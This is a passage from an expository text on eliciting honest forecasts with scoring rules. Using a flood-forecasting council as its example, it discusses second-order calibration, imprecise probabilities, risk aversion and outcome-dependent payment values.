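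The next two peaks have a covariance of 0.25 under the engineer's forecast, which is the variance of her posterior for θ, and zero under the hydrologist's. The council can tell the two forecasters apart by asking each for the 97.5% quantile of the average peak over several years, without needing a joint distribution.

| Years in the average | Engineer's report | Hydrologist's report |
|---|---|---|
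| 1 | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 6.55 |
| 10 | 6.16 | 5.69 |
| No limit | 5.98 | 5.00 |

Each of these is the best report under ordinary quantile loss. As the number of years grows, the average approaches θ, and the engineer's report approaches the 97.5% quantile of her posterior for θ. But the council has to wait ten years to score a ten-year average.

A forecast for a pair of outcomes determines only the mean and variance of the belief about θ. Suppose one person has a uniform prior for a coin's chance of heads, and another thinks the chance is either 0.21 or 0.79, with equal probability. Both assign a probability of 1/3 to two heads in a row and 1/4 to three. They first differ on four in a row, to which they assign 0.200 and 0.194 respectively. In general, forecasts of k flips determine the averages of θ, θ², …, θᵏ, and only forecasts for every k determine the whole belief.

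Johnson and colleagues mainly ask whether a trained model's stated ignorance matches its actual errors. They call a model second-order calibrated if, among inputs it can't tell apart, the true probabilities have the average and covariance it reports. They prove that this holds exactly when the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Estimating uncertainty from pairs doesn't require the model to contain the true distribution, so it addresses the problem in the previous section, where uncertainty shrank while the error stayed. In one simulation with plenty of data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process both became confident in a region where they fitted badly, while a method that outputs second-order distributions reported high uncertainty in a region where it fitted well. The uncertainty estimated from pairs matched the actual squared error, even where the model fitted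 badly. The pair-based method also beat a range of alternatives on images that people label differently.

The data must contain two independent outcomes for the same input, such as labels from two people for one image. Such pairs are harder to get for rivers. If two consecutive springs fall in the same wet spell, their peaks will be correlated even for a forecaster who knows the long-run mean exactly. The council would then mistake the effect of the weather for ignorance about θ.

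### Forecasters with a set of distributions

Suppose the engineer won't choose a prior and will say only that the mean peak is between 4 and 6 metres. Each value from 5.96 to 7.96 metres is then the best 97.5% quantile to report for some possible mean. Without probabilities for θ, she has no single expected loss to minimise, so the main proof doesn't apply to her.

The council might ask for the whole range instead. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study forecasters whose belief is a set of distributions, for instance that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. They call a score proper if the truthful set does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the set, and strictly proper if the truthful set also does better under at least one.

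They prove that no strictly proper score of this kind exists. In terms of losses, the argument is as follows:

1. Take a forecaster who knows nothing about the chance of rain, so that her set contains every probability. Propriety requires that, for each probability p, her report of "anything from 0 to 1" has an expected loss under p no higher than that of the precise report p.
2. Take another forecaster who is sure that the chance is exactly p. Propriety requires that her report of p has an expected loss under p no higher than that of "anything from 0 to 1".
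3. Both reports therefore have the same expected loss under p. But strict propriety requires the second forecaster's own report to have a strictly lower one.

The same comparison works for any set that contains p. Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper score must be constant across all forecasts. (Strictly speaking, it could still punish a forecaster for an outcome that she had called impossible.)

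Their solution is to involve the person who will use the forecast. The council announces that it will combine the reported set into one distribution by a weighted average, with weights drawn at random after it sees the report. It then pays the forecaster a share of the benefit from its decision, much as Savage's oil company pays its geologists.

Suppose the forecaster's range for rain is 0.6 to 0.8 and she reports l to u. The council draws a weight w evenly between 0 and 1, forms the probability wl + (1 − w)u, and applies the Brier score. If she also averages her own two probabilities with weight w, her expected excess loss is

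(a² + ab + b²)/3, where a = l − 0.6 and b = u − 0.8.

This is zero only if she reports both ends truthfully. If the council had announced a fixed weight of one half, only the midpoint would matter, and she could just as well report the single number 0.7.

The scheme rewards honesty only if the forecaster judges her own report by the council's weights, letting them settle what she is undecided about. Under those weights, a flat 0.7 has an expected loss 0.0033 higher than the interval. But if she thinks there is one fixed chance of rain that she doesn't know, the flat 0.7 has an expected loss 0.0033 lower than the interval, whatever that chance is. This is because the randomness of w adds variance to the probability that the council scores, and a flat report avoids that variance.

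The impossibility result has older versions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts that state a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued score of this kind is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce are incompatible. Joyce holds that degrees of belief are rational because of their accuracy, and that sets of probabilities should represent them.

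Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, avoid the problem by keeping an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and looking at all the forecasts that the person would find acceptable under it. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, one who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and one who puts it at 0.6, and she won't average them. What the council learns from her acceptable forecasts depends on how she makes decisions.

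- If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one of her probabilities, the acceptable forecasts are 0.3 and 0.6. The council recovers her set exactly, including the gap.
- If she accepts any forecast that no alternative beats under all of her probabilities, the acceptable forecasts are everything from 0.3 to 0.6.
- If she wants the best worst case, only one forecast is acceptable. With the Brier score it is 0.5.

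In the last case, the cautious forecast also depends on the score. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score for which it would be 0.577.

In the other two cases, the set doesn't depend on which strictly proper score the council uses. But the council has to learn every forecast she finds acceptable, and it scores only one. If she names only 0.3, her score gives her no reason to mention 0.6.

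### Forecasters who dislike risk

The main proof also assumed that the forecaster wants the lowest average loss. A person whose income depends on the score may care more about avoiding a very large loss.

Suppose the council pays the engineer a fixed fee, minus £10,000 for each unit of quantile loss on her 97.5% quantile. A peak one metre above her report then costs her £9,750. Suppose too that she minimises the average of e^L instead of the average of L. Someone with this attitude would pay about £4,300 to avoid a coin flip for £10,000. The condition for her best report becomes

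E[e^L(q,Y) (1{Y ≤ q} − τ)] = 0.

This is the old condition with each outcome weighted by e^L. High peaks above the stated level cause the largest losses, so they get the most extra weight, and she raises her report. Solving the equation for her predictive distribution, with different charges, gives:

| Charge per unit of loss | Reported 97.5% quantile | Her own probability of a higher peak |
|---|---|---|
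| £100 | 7.19 | 2.5% |
| £10,000 | 7.38 | 1.7% |
| £20,000 | 7.61 | 1.0% |

Here she reports something other than her belief. The council can't tell this from the number alone, because a forecaster who was indifferent to risk and had a predictive standard deviation of 1.21 metres would also report 7.38. For a yes-or-no event, the same attitude to risk moves the report towards 50%. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and pays £10,000 times the Brier score, her best report is 64%.

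The simplest remedy is to keep the stakes small. With a charge of £100 per unit, the engineer's report moves by less than two millimetres. But small stakes give her less reason to think carefully about her answer.

The council can instead reward the engineer with a chance to win a fixed prize, a method economists call a binarised scoring rule. She wins with probability 1 − L/M, where L is her loss and M is the largest possible loss. Because she either gets the prize or doesn't, her expected utility rises linearly with her overall chance of winning, 1 − E[L]/M. She maximises that chance by minimising her expected loss, however much she dislikes risk. This assumes she combines probabilities correctly, treating a half chance of a half chance as a quarter chance.

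Quantile loss has no upper limit if peaks can be arbitrarily high. The council can keep the loss bounded by choosing a rule from Kiefer's wider family whose rescaling levels off at both ends.

If the council knows her attitude to risk, it can also adjust the charge. For an engineer who minimises the average of e to the power of her charge, measured in units of £10,000, it should charge ln(1 + L) instead of L. She then minimises the average of 1 + L, so she reports her honest quantile. If the council misjudged her attitude, some distortion would remain.

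### When the outcome changes what the payment is worth

Lottery tickets do not help if the value of the prize depends on the outcome. Schervish and colleagues mention a forecaster whose preferred report depends on which of two currencies her Brier score is paid in, because the exchange rate depends on the event she is forecasting. The engineer would be in the same position if she expected a flood to damage her house and leave her short of money.

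Suppose a pound is worth w(y) to her when the outcome is y, and she is otherwise indifferent to risk. She minimises the average of w(Y)L(q, Y), so her best report is the τ-quantile of the distribution with density proportional to w(y) times her predictive density. If a pound is worth twice as much to her after a peak above 7 metres, she reports 7.49 instead of 7.19.

Impatience has the same effect when the outcome determines the date of payment. Suppose she must report the median waiting time until the next flood, and the council settles payment on the day of the flood. She believes the waiting time is exponential with a mean of 10 years, so her honest median is 6.9 years. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, w(y) is e^(−0.05y), and the weighted distribution is exponential with a mean of 6.7 years. Her best report is then 4.6 years, because she cares less about later losses.

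The council can cancel this effect by adding interest to the charge at her discount rate, if it knows the rate. It can also ask for the probability of a flood within ten years and settle the charge at the end of that period, whether or not there has been a flood.
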